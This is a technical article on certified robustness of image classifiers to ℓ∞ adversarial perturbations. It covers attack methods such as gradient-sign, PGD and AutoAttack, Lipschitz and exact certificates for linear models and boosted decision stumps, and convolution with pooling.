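# Certified robustness to ℓ∞ adversarial perturbations in simple architectures

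## Bounded perturbations, margins and certificates

A classifier is certifiably robust at an input when someone can prove that no small change to that input alters its answer. Researchers became interested in such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a trained model answer wrongly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case. Shifting the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record made GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, label it a gibbon. Many defences followed, and stronger attacks defeated most of them. A proof would rule out every attack for the inputs and the size of change that it covers.

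The difficulty of proving robustness depends on the form of the classifier. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst possible change. For a function that is convex in its input, a standard solver can compute the lowest value that any allowed change produces. Neither method is practical for an ordinary deep network, so the proof has to use a bound instead. Simple architectures are well suited to studying this problem because several of them allow a complete proof of a page or less.

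### What the attacker may do

The classifiers in question compute one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_k(x)$, and answer with the class whose score is highest. If $y$ is the correct class, the margin at $x$ is

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

A positive margin means a correct answer, and an attacker wants to make it negative.

The ℓ∞ norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its coordinates, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around $x$ contains every input that differs from $x$ by at most ε in each coordinate. In two dimensions the ball is a square. For an image it is a cube with one dimension per pixel value, cut off where values would fall outside the valid range from 0 to 1. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so an attacker can change every pixel by ε at once. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses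 the standard version of this threat model, in which the attacker also knows the classifier completely and may pick any point in the ball.

Goodfellow and colleagues motivated the ℓ∞ norm by sensor precision. An 8-bit image discards differences finer than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier's output should not depend on them.

Two datasets recur, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST consists of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all 32-by-32 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual values of ε are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Although 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255, MNIST pixels are close to binary, and people can still read the digits after changes of that size. There is still a limit on ε, because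 an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and use it to discredit an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

### Two bounds on one number

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right at every point of the ball around them. Attacks give an upper bound on it, and certificates give a lower bound.

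A successful attack produces an adversarial example, which proves that the model is not robust at that input, but a failed attack is inconclusive because a better one might succeed. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack, is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share that the model classifies correctly and for which robustness is proved at the stated ε, is a lower bound. It counts only correct classifications because a certificate alone proves only that the model's answer stays the same. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a model that is confidently wrong at a certified input is wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

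The certified lower bound on robust accuracy is sometimes close to the upper bound found by attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked an MNIST network with a verified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3 and reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, and only about 64 of the 10,000 test images are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

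The certified radius at an input is the perturbation size up to which the proof holds. It cannot exceed the true distance to the nearest misclassified input, and a certificate is exact when the two are equal. Exact certificates are hard to compute because complete verification of networks with ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) is NP-complete, so most certificates rely on a relaxation. A relaxation replaces the set of outputs the network can produce, or the optimisation problem that describes the worst attack, with something larger and easier to handle. If the margin stays positive even at the worst point of the larger set, the proof is valid. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because that point may correspond to a real adversarial example or to no input at all. Raghunathan and colleagues used a relaxation to show that no attack at ε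 = 0.1 could push the error of one small MNIST network above 35%. The network therefore had a certified accuracy of 65%, compared with 95.8% accuracy on unaltered test images.

A model can thus be hard to fool but also hard to certify. Brau and colleagues give an example of the reverse, a linear classifier with small margins, whose exact certificates are easy to compute but too small to be useful.

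### How the attacks work

The one-step gradient-sign attack, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes the gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one backward pass through the network. At ε = 0.25, it made a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images. For a linear score with two classes, it is the worst-case attack because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. For a nonlinear score, it relies on the gradient at a single point, and training can make that gradient misleading without making the model more robust. Raghunathan and colleagues describe defences whose loss curves so sharply near the training points that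 the linear approximation becomes meaningless there, an effect known as gradient masking.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. After each one it clips every coordinate back to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the ball and, on MNIST at ε = 0.3, took 40 or 100 steps of size 0.01. Their results for one and the same network show how far a robustness figure depends on the effort behind it:

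| Attack on one MNIST network, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 98.8% |
| gradient sign, one step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence was suggestive, but they conceded that it could not rule out an isolated point in the ball with a higher loss.

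Croce and Hein found two ways in which PGD can fail badly. A fixed step size is often a poor choice, and when a model is very confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks until it is rounded to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant can make the attack work again without changing any of the model's decisions. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients.

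For all but one of 49 models with deterministic defences, AutoAttack produced a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Using varied attacks mattered, as one CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% against the scale-free version. On MNIST, the gradient-free search usually lowered accuracy the most of the four attacks. AutoAttack then became the common way to compare defences, and by 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard listed AutoAttack accuracies for more than 120 of them, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). These accuracies are still only upper bounds on the defences' true robust accuracy.

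### The half-margin certificate

The simplest general certificate needs one fact about the classifier, namely how fast its scores can change. A score is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ if it never changes by more than the ℓ∞ distance between two inputs. Suppose that every score has this property and that an attacker moves $x$ to $x'$, no more than ε away. The correct score can drop by at most ε, and any rival score can rise by at most ε:

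$$f_y(x') \ge f_y(x) - \varepsilon, \qquad f_j(x') \le f_j(x) + \varepsilon.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$f_y(x') - f_j(x') \ge f_y(x) - f_j(x) - 2\varepsilon \ge m(x) - 2\varepsilon.$$

When ε is less than half the margin, the right-hand side is positive, so the prediction cannot change. For example, if the two scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the margin is 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.2. At ε = 0.19, the leading score is at least 0.71 and the other is at most 0.69. At ε = 0.2, they could tie at 0.7.

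If the scores have a Lipschitz constant $L$ instead of 1, the radius becomes $m(x)/(2L)$. Brau and colleagues state this as one case of a theorem that also covers other norms. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the radius, because it makes both the margin and $L$ ten times larger.

The factor of two allows for a perturbation that both lowers the correct score and raises a rival score at the maximum rate. Such a perturbation need not exist. If the two scores are $x_1 + 0.4$ and $x_1$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate, the gap between them is 0.4 everywhere, so no perturbation can make the rival score higher, yet the half-margin rule certifies a radius of only 0.2. The certificate is valid in both examples, but whether it is exact depends on how the scores change together.

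To apply the rule one needs $L$. For a linear score $w \cdot x$, Hölder's inequality supplies it. If δ is a perturbation with no coordinate larger than ε in absolute value, then

$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \varepsilon \,\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The reason is that each term $w_i \delta_i$ contributes at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$. Setting every $\delta_i$ to ε times the sign of $w_i$ reaches the bound, so it cannot be improved, and the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of a linear score is exactly $\|w\|_1$.

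This explains why high dimension helps attackers. Suppose each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has a weight of size 0.01. A worst-case perturbation with ε = 0.1 then moves the score by 0.784, while changes of the same size with random signs largely cancel and typically move it by about 0.03.

A similar inequality holds for nonlinear functions. Raghunathan and colleagues show that a function can rise within the ball by at most ε times the maximum ℓ1 norm of its gradient over the ball. The gradient-sign attack uses only the gradient at the centre, but a certificate has to account for the gradient everywhere in the ball, and computing the maximum norm is intractable for most networks.

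The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an easily computed upper bound on the network's constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that when one function feeds into another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants. This bound is usually far too pessimistic for a network trained without regard to it. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of 1,024, so a margin of 0.4 certifies a radius of only about 0.0002, a twentieth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The half-margin certificate becomes useful when the network is designed to have a small constant, as 1-Lipschitz networks are, and training also increases the margins.

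Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions. It certifies a radius $r$ in Euclidean distance, which gives only a weak ℓ∞ guarantee in high dimension, because a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only $r/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about $r/55$.

### Whether norm balls are worth certifying

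Some researchers doubt that robustness within a norm ball bears on security. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers do not confine themselves to such balls. Someone can fool a face-recognition system by wearing specially patterned glasses, and a sticker can make a car's vision system misread a stop sign. The threat model is too weak because it excludes these attacks. It also gives the attacker control over every pixel, which few real attackers have, so in that respect it is too strong.

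Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, accept that the threat model is artificial but defend it as a minimum requirement. They argue that a classifier is unfit for security-critical use if its answer changes when the picture looks the same to everyone, whatever else attackers might try. They add that nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same" that could replace the ℓp ball. One could use a second neural network to measure similarity, but an attacker could fool it along with the classifier, which would make the proof worthless. The certification methods also extend to some changes that are not norm-bounded. For instance, a rotated image lies far outside a small ball around the original, but one can bound the rotation's parameters instead.

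The argument from a minimum requirement is hard to fault, but it only supports being robust at small ε, and a model might be robust without anyone having proved it. To argue for proof, Mangal and colleagues rely on the history of broken defences. Croce and Hein's results are good evidence for this argument, because they show that researchers who tested their own models in good faith repeatedly overestimated their robustness. A certificate also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mangal and colleagues prove that expected accuracy against any attacker limited to ε is at least the expected certified accuracy, assuming that inputs of different classes lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label does not change within ε of any input.

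They write that certified defences had not yet been widely adopted and that the effect of the research on practice was unclear. The progress they describe is also of limited help for ℓ∞, because it concerns Euclidean balls of radius 36/255. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean norm about twelve times that radius.

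## Linear classifiers and boosted decision stumps

The ℓ∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is a product of intervals, $[x_i - \varepsilon,\, x_i + \varepsilon]$ for each coordinate $i$, so the attacker can choose a point from each interval independently. In a Euclidean ball, a large change to one coordinate reduces how much the others can change.

This independence makes exact certificates possible for any classifier whose score adds up one term per coordinate. Take two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and a classifier that answers with the sign of

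$$F(x) = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i).$$

The answer is correct when $yF(x)$ is positive, so the attacker wants to make $yF$ as low as possible. Its lowest value in the ball is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} yF(x+\delta) = yc + \sum_i \min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} y\,g_i(x_i + \delta_i).$$

No perturbation can push a term below its minimum, so the left side is at least as large as the right. The two sides are equal because the attacker can choose the worst value for each coordinate separately, and the combined perturbation still lies in the ball. For an MNIST image, one search in 784 dimensions becomes 784 one-dimensional searches. If the sum of the minima is positive, the classifier is robust at $x$. If it is negative, the combined perturbation is an adversarial example, so no input is left undecided.

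The argument holds whenever we can find the minimum of each term $g_i$ over an interval, even if the terms are not linear, convex or continuous.

### The exact attack on a linear score

For a linear score $F(x) = w \cdot x + b$, each term $w_i x_i$ is lowest at one end of its interval. Against an input of class $1$, the worst attack is therefore

$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i),$$

and against class $-1$ the signs are reversed. The attack lowers $yF$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. A correctly classified input reaches the decision boundary when this loss equals the original score, which gives the exact radius

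$$r = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Let $w = (0.5, -0.3, 0.2)$, $b = -0.1$ and $x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5)$. The score is $0.30 - 0.06 + 0.10 - 0.10 = 0.24$. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1, so the radius is also 0.24. At ε = 0.1, the worst attack moves the input to $(0.5, 0.3, 0.4)$, where the score is 0.14. At ε = 0.24, it moves the input to $(0.36, 0.44, 0.26)$, where the score is zero.

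With several classes, each having its own weight vector $w_k$, the gap between the correct score and a rival score is itself linear, with weights $w_y - w_j$. The same calculation applies to each rival in turn, and the smallest result is the radius:

$$r = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_1}.$$

The class with the second-highest score is not always the one that the smallest perturbation can reach. Suppose the correct class leads a second class by 0.3 and a third by 0.4, and the ℓ1 norms of the corresponding weight differences are 1.5 and 4. Reaching the second class takes an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, but reaching the third takes only 0.4/4 = 0.1. Using weight differences also removes the slack in the half-margin certificate, because weights that two classes share cancel out.

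In images, pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The allowed set is still a product of intervals, now running from $\max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$ to $\min(1, x_i + \varepsilon)$, so the attack remains exact if the attacker clips each coordinate at the limits. However, the formula for the radius becomes a lower bound. If the third coordinate in the example is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the score is 0.16 and the formula gives a radius of 0.16. But that coordinate stops at zero when ε = 0.1, and the other two don't bring the score to zero until ε = 0.175. The exact distance can be found by sorting the values of ε at which coordinates hit their limits and following the worst score from one to the next. The correction can be large on MNIST, where most pixels start at or near a limit.

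### Many weak clues

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original test images and 99% of them after the gradient-sign attack at ε = 0.25. The attack adds one fixed pattern of +ε and −ε pixel changes to every 3 and the reverse pattern to every 7. A human observer sees no connection between the pattern and either digit.

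Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this fragility to high dimension, in which many small weights add up to a large ℓ1 norm. Dimension alone does not make a model fragile, because the score on unaltered inputs may also grow with the number of coordinates. A model becomes fragile when it relies on many features that are each only weakly informative. Suppose that 784 features each average 0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5, and that the classifier adds them up. For the first class, the score averages 39.2 with a standard deviation of 14, so the classifier is wrong on only about one in 400 inputs. The typical radius is 39.2/784 = 0.05. An attack at ε = 0.1 shifts the average score to −39.2, and the classifier is then right on only about one in 400 inputs. Adding more features of the same kind would make the model still more accurate on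 clean data but leave the typical radius at 0.05, because independent noise largely cancels in the sum, while a coordinated attack shifts every feature in the direction that hurts the score.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the explanation to deep networks, which they considered too linear to resist such attacks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this extension, reporting that the path from an image to its gradient-sign adversarial example crosses many of a network's linear regions, typically more than a path in a random direction does. For linear models, the explanation does not depend on the assumption that deep networks behave almost linearly.

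### Putting the attack inside the loss

Because the worst attack has a formula, a linear model can train against it without generating a single adversarial example. Ordinary logistic regression minimises the average of $\zeta(-y(w \cdot x + b))$ over the training data, where $\zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$. This loss rises as $y(w \cdot x + b)$ falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. Substituting the worst score gives

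$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result, but their printed formula multiplies the whole bracket by $y$, which is correct only for $y = 1$. The expression inside ζ is convex in $w$ and $b$, and ζ is convex and increasing, so the loss is convex. A standard solver can find the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss on the training set. Adversarial training of a deep network has no such guarantee, because neither the attack nor the training reliably finds its optimum.

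The formula resembles ℓ1 regularization, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the training loss to keep the weights small. That penalty shrinks the weights equally strongly however well the model is doing. In the adversarial loss, the norm is inside the brackets, so the strength with which each example shrinks the weights through the norm is ε times the logistic function of the bracketed expression. The logistic function is about 0.007 for an example that still has a score of 5 in its favour after the worst attack, and about 0.993 for one that the attack leaves with a score of 5 against it. The shrinkage therefore weakens as the model becomes confidently robust. If the model cannot fit the data well, the shrinkage persists, and adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

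With several classes, ℓ1 regularization overstates the attacker's power even more. It penalises each class's weights as though the attacker could move every score independently, but a single perturbation can rarely align with all the weight vectors at once. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar effect in maxout networks on MNIST. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the training error stuck above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but didn't help. The comparison is only suggestive, because ε and the ℓ1 coefficient multiply different quantities and a maxout network is not linear.

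A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere, so even exact training cannot make it flat around the training points and steep between them.

### Stumps and their exact certificate

A decision stump is flat almost everywhere. It compares one coordinate with a threshold and outputs one of two numbers. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

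$$f(x) = w_l + w_r\,\mathbb{1}[x_c \ge b],$$

so the output is $w_l$ below the threshold $b$ and $w_l + w_r$ from the threshold upwards. Boosting builds an ensemble by adding stumps one at a time and fitting each new one to reduce the loss that remains. The ensemble adds up the outputs of its stumps and answers with the sign of the total.

All the stumps that test the same coordinate add up to a step function of that coordinate. The whole ensemble is therefore a sum of one-coordinate terms, and an exact certificate is possible. The half-margin certificate would be useless here, because a step has no finite Lipschitz constant. Andriushchenko and Hein's algorithm works through the coordinates as follows:

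1. Gather the stumps that test coordinate $k$, and add up their outputs at the left end of the interval, $x_k - \varepsilon$.
2. Sort the thresholds that lie within the interval.
3. Move to the right, updating the total at each threshold, and remember the total that is worst for the correct class and where it occurs.
4. Add up the worst totals of all the coordinates. The classifier is robust at $x$ if the sum favours the correct class.

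Sorting takes most of the time, so checking one input against $T$ stumps takes $O(T \log T)$ time. With several classes, the difference between two class scores is also an ensemble of stumps, so running the procedure once for each rival class determines whether the prediction is robust.

Here is a small case with four stumps, an input $x = (0.6, 0.2)$ of class $1$, and ε = 0.3.

| Stump | Coordinate | Threshold | Output below | Output from threshold up |
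|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| D | 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

At $x$ the total is 1.2. The attacker can move the first coordinate to any value between 0.3 and 0.9. Stumps A, B and C together output 0.4 when this coordinate is between 0.3 and 0.4, −0.1 between 0.4 and 0.5, 0.8 between 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.4 from 0.8 to 0.9. The second coordinate cannot cross 0.5, so stump D still outputs 0.4. The lowest possible total is −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, which is positive, so the input is provably robust.

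The worst point lies inside the interval for the first coordinate, so an attack that tried only the corners of the ball would miss it. PGD would not move from its starting point, because the gradient of a step function is zero wherever it exists.

The same procedure finds the smallest adversarial perturbation. The worst total can change only when ε becomes large enough to move a coordinate across another threshold, so the procedure only needs to test those values of ε in increasing order, which takes time of order $T^2 \log T$. In the example, the prediction first changes at ε = 0.5, when the second coordinate reaches the threshold of stump D.

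### Training robust stumps

Andriushchenko and Hein also used the exact worst score in training. Once a new stump's coordinate and threshold are fixed, the robust loss is convex in its two output values, which makes the best values easy to find. They try thresholds just beyond $x_i - \varepsilon$ and $x_i + \varepsilon$ for every training value $x_i$ and keep the best. Each new stump is therefore optimal given the existing ensemble, although the ensemble as a whole is still built greedily. With $n$ training examples, each update takes on the order of $n^2 T \log T$ operations for each coordinate considered.

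The table gives some of their results for two-class tasks. Robust error is the share of test inputs for which the model misclassifies at least one point in the surrounding ball. The values for stumps are exact. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but contains images of clothing and shoes.

| Task | ε | Standard stumps: error | Standard stumps: robust error | Robust stumps: error | Robust stumps: robust error |
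|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 1.7% | 99.9% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 0.5% | 85.4% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandal or sneaker | 0.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 5.7% | 10.8% |
| Speed-limit signs, 30 or 70 | 8/255 | 11.3% | 53.7% | 12.9% | 27.6% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.3 | 2.9% | 98.5% | 5.1% | 10.9% |

Standard stumps are almost as fragile as linear models, even though they are flat nearly everywhere, because their thresholds can lie very close to the data. Robust training reduces clean accuracy somewhat on every task in the table and removes most of the robust error on all but the speed-limit signs. However, these are easy problems, and the breast cancer figures come from 137 test cases and an ensemble of two stumps. Certification is very fast. The algorithm took 48 milliseconds for all 1,990 test images of the digits 2 and 6. A general-purpose mixed-integer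 solver, which handles optimisation problems with yes-or-no choices, took 14.5 seconds.

### Why trees need a bound

A tree with more than one level may test one coordinate and then another, so its output no longer splits into one-coordinate terms. A single tree is still easy to certify, because each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, and one only has to find the boxes that overlap the ball and take the worst of their outputs. An ensemble is much harder, because one tree's output may be worst when a pixel is dark and another's when the same pixel is bright. Kantchelian and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding the worst input in the ball for the ensemble as a whole is NP-hard.

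Andriushchenko and Hein's bound lets every tree have its own worst case:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_t y f_t(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_t \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y f_t(x+\delta).$$

If the right side is positive, the input is robust. For the four stumps above, the separate minima are −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, which add up to −0.1, so the bound is inconclusive even though the true worst total is 0.3. Stumps B and C cannot both reach their minima at the same input, because B needs the first coordinate to be below 0.5 and C needs it to be at least 0.8.

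The bound is tight for trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained to do well on it. For their robust trees of depth four on eight two-class tasks, it exceeded the exact robust error by at most half a percentage point. For standard trees on the digits 2 and 6, the bound was 100% and the exact robust error was 89.6%. The bound was also looser on the full ten-class problems. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it was 15.8%. A mixed-integer solver lowered this to 12.5% but took five and a half days, compared with 4.6 seconds for the bound. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, the bound was 25.9% and the solver's figure was 23.2%.

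Andriushchenko and Hein compared their trees with the provably robust convolutional networks of the time. For each dataset, the table shows the network with the lowest certified robust error in their comparison. Gowal and colleagues trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with interval bounds, and Croce and colleagues trained the Fashion-MNIST network.

| Dataset | ε | Robust trees: error | Robust trees: certified robust error | Best network: error | Best network: certified robust error |
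|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.68% | 12.46% | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 14.15% | 23.17% | 14.50% | 30.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.46% | 74.69% | 50.51% | 67.96% |

Some networks did much worse than the best ones. The relaxation method of Wong and colleagues certified robust errors of 26.92% on MNIST and 78.22% on CIFAR-10, both higher than the trees'. Andriushchenko and Hein concluded that robust training at large ε had constrained networks so heavily that they performed like models that base each decision on individual pixels.

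That was a fair criticism of the networks, but it is weak evidence that trees suit images. MNIST is unusually well suited to thresholds. More than 80% of its pixel values are exactly 0 or 1, and in the two-class model for 2s and 6s, robust training placed nearly all the thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where a change of 0.3 cannot move such a pixel across them. CIFAR-10's pixel values have no comparable gap, and the trees misclassified more than half of its unaltered test images. Andriushchenko and Hein recommend their method mainly for tabular data, and they warn that shifting the traffic-sign images by a few pixels would ruin the trees' performance. On MNIST, networks soon extended their lead. A network that Croce and Hein attacked in 2020 had a certified robust error of 6.68% at the same ε.

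### Faster training and exact smoothing

The 2019 training method takes time proportional to the square of the number of training examples, n. *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to order $n \log n$ by directly minimising the number of training errors under attack, which allows the best pair of outputs for a candidate split to be found in constant time. Across 18 two-class datasets, single trees trained this way had an average robust accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 75.0% for trees trained with the 2019 method and 29.2% for ordinary decision trees. On the digits 2 and 6, the figures were 89.5%, 83.9% and 1.8%. Guo and colleagues scaled their features to run from −1 to 1, so their ε of 0.4 for these digits corresponds to 0.2 on the usual scale, and the results are not directly comparable with those of 2019.

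Large ensembles remain hard to verify exactly, even when they can be trained faster. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification times on tabular datasets grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees.

The separation of stumps into coordinates is also useful beyond the ℓ∞ ball. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) applied it to randomized smoothing in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*. Randomized smoothing normally estimates a classifier's behaviour under noise from around 100,000 samples per input. If the noise is independent across coordinates, so are the step functions that make up a stump ensemble. Their method rounds the stumps' outputs to a grid and adds the coordinates one at a time, tracking the probability of every possible total. This gives the exact distribution of the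 score and a certificate free of sampling error. Certifying about 2,000 images of 2s and 6s with more than 500 stumps took roughly 1.2 seconds. But their radii are in the ℓ1 and Euclidean norms, and converting a Euclidean radius to ℓ∞ for a 784-pixel image divides it by 28.

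## A linear convolution followed by pooling

Each threshold in a boosted tree applies to a particular pixel, so shifting an image slightly can make the predictions wrong. A convolution is less sensitive to position because it applies the same few weights everywhere in the image. The simplest convolutional classifier pools the convolution's outputs into a small set of numbers and computes a linear score from them.

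Take a one-dimensional signal $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and a filter $w$ with $q$ weights. The convolution slides the filter along the signal and computes a weighted sum at each position:

$$z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{q} w_k\, x_{i+k-1}.$$

These outputs form a feature map. Without padding, the filter has to fit inside the signal, so there are $d - q + 1$ outputs. Circular padding joins the end of the signal to its beginning and gives $d$ outputs. The stride is the distance the filter moves between outputs, usually 1. Average pooling replaces a window of outputs with its mean, and max pooling replaces it with its maximum. Global pooling uses the whole feature map as its window.

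For the signal (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and the filter (1, −1), each output is a value minus its right-hand neighbour. Without padding, the outputs are −0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Circular padding adds a fourth, 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Global max pooling gives 0.5 in both cases.

### Multiplying the layers' constants

Each output of a convolution is a linear score with the filter's weights $w$, so the convolution's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is $\|w\|_1$. Mean and max pooling each have a constant of 1. If no value changes by more than ε, their mean can't either. The maximum can't rise by more than ε because no value does, and it can't fall by more than ε because the value that was largest falls by at most ε. Shifting every value by ε changes both the mean and the maximum by exactly ε, so the constant can't be smaller than 1.

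Suppose a two-class classifier has several filters $w^{(c)}$, pools each feature map to one number $p_c$, and answers with the sign of $F(x) = b + \sum_c v_c p_c$. Multiplying the constants along each path and adding up the paths gives the certified radius

$$r = \frac{|F(x)|}{\sum_c |v_c|\,\|w^{(c)}\|_1}.$$

The formula is valid for both kinds of pooling, but it can be very loose. With circular padding, the filter (1, −1) has the outputs $x_1 - x_2,\ x_2 - x_3,\ \dots,\ x_d - x_1$, which sum to zero, so global average pooling returns zero for every signal. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, while the product of the layers' constants is 2. Each layer can reach its own limit, but any perturbation that raises one output of this convolution lowers others, and these changes cancel in the average.

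### Averaging leaves only the mean

The cancellation is a case of a general fact. With circular padding and stride 1, each input value meets each weight of the filter exactly once, so

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{q} w_k \left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_{i+k-1}\right) = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{q} w_k\Big)\,\bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the input. The inner average does not depend on $k$, because moving around a ring does not change the mean of its values. The true Lipschitz constant is $|\sum_k w_k|$, compared with $\sum_k |w_k|$ for the product. The two agree only when no two weights have opposite signs.

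Adding filters does not help, because each contributes another multiple of $\bar{x}$, and adding linear convolutions does not help either. For a greyscale image, the classifier compares average brightness with a threshold. On MNIST it could tell digits apart only by how much ink they contain. Ignoring pixel limits, its exact ℓ∞ radius is the distance between the image's mean and the threshold, and the worst attack uniformly lightens or darkens the image.

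This result depends on the padding and the stride. Without padding, the filter (1, −1) followed by global average pooling computes $(x_1 - x_d)/(d-1)$, which has a Lipschitz constant of $2/(d-1)$. With stride 2 and an even $d$, the windows don't overlap, so the output is the average of $x_1 - x_2,\ x_3 - x_4$ and so on. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, so the product is exact. The output also depends on position. In the four-value example, shifting the signal by one place changes the output from −0.2 to 0.2.

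Strides have a similar effect in practical networks. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, cite a finding by Azulay and Weiss that a one-pixel shift can change a trained network's output with 30% probability. They attribute much of this to downsampling on a fixed grid, so they instead choose, for each image, the grid whose values have the largest norm.

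In all these linear cases, convolution, average pooling and a linear score combine into a single weight vector, so the radius formula for linear classifiers gives the exact answer and there is no need to multiply constants.

### A white dot and a black dot

A shift-invariant classifier gives the same answer to every circular shift of an input. Theorem 1 of *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows what this requires of a linear classifier, with or without a convolution. The classifier can separate two sets of training signals, together with all their shifts, only if every signal in one set has a lower mean than every signal in the other. The best separator then gives every coordinate the same weight.

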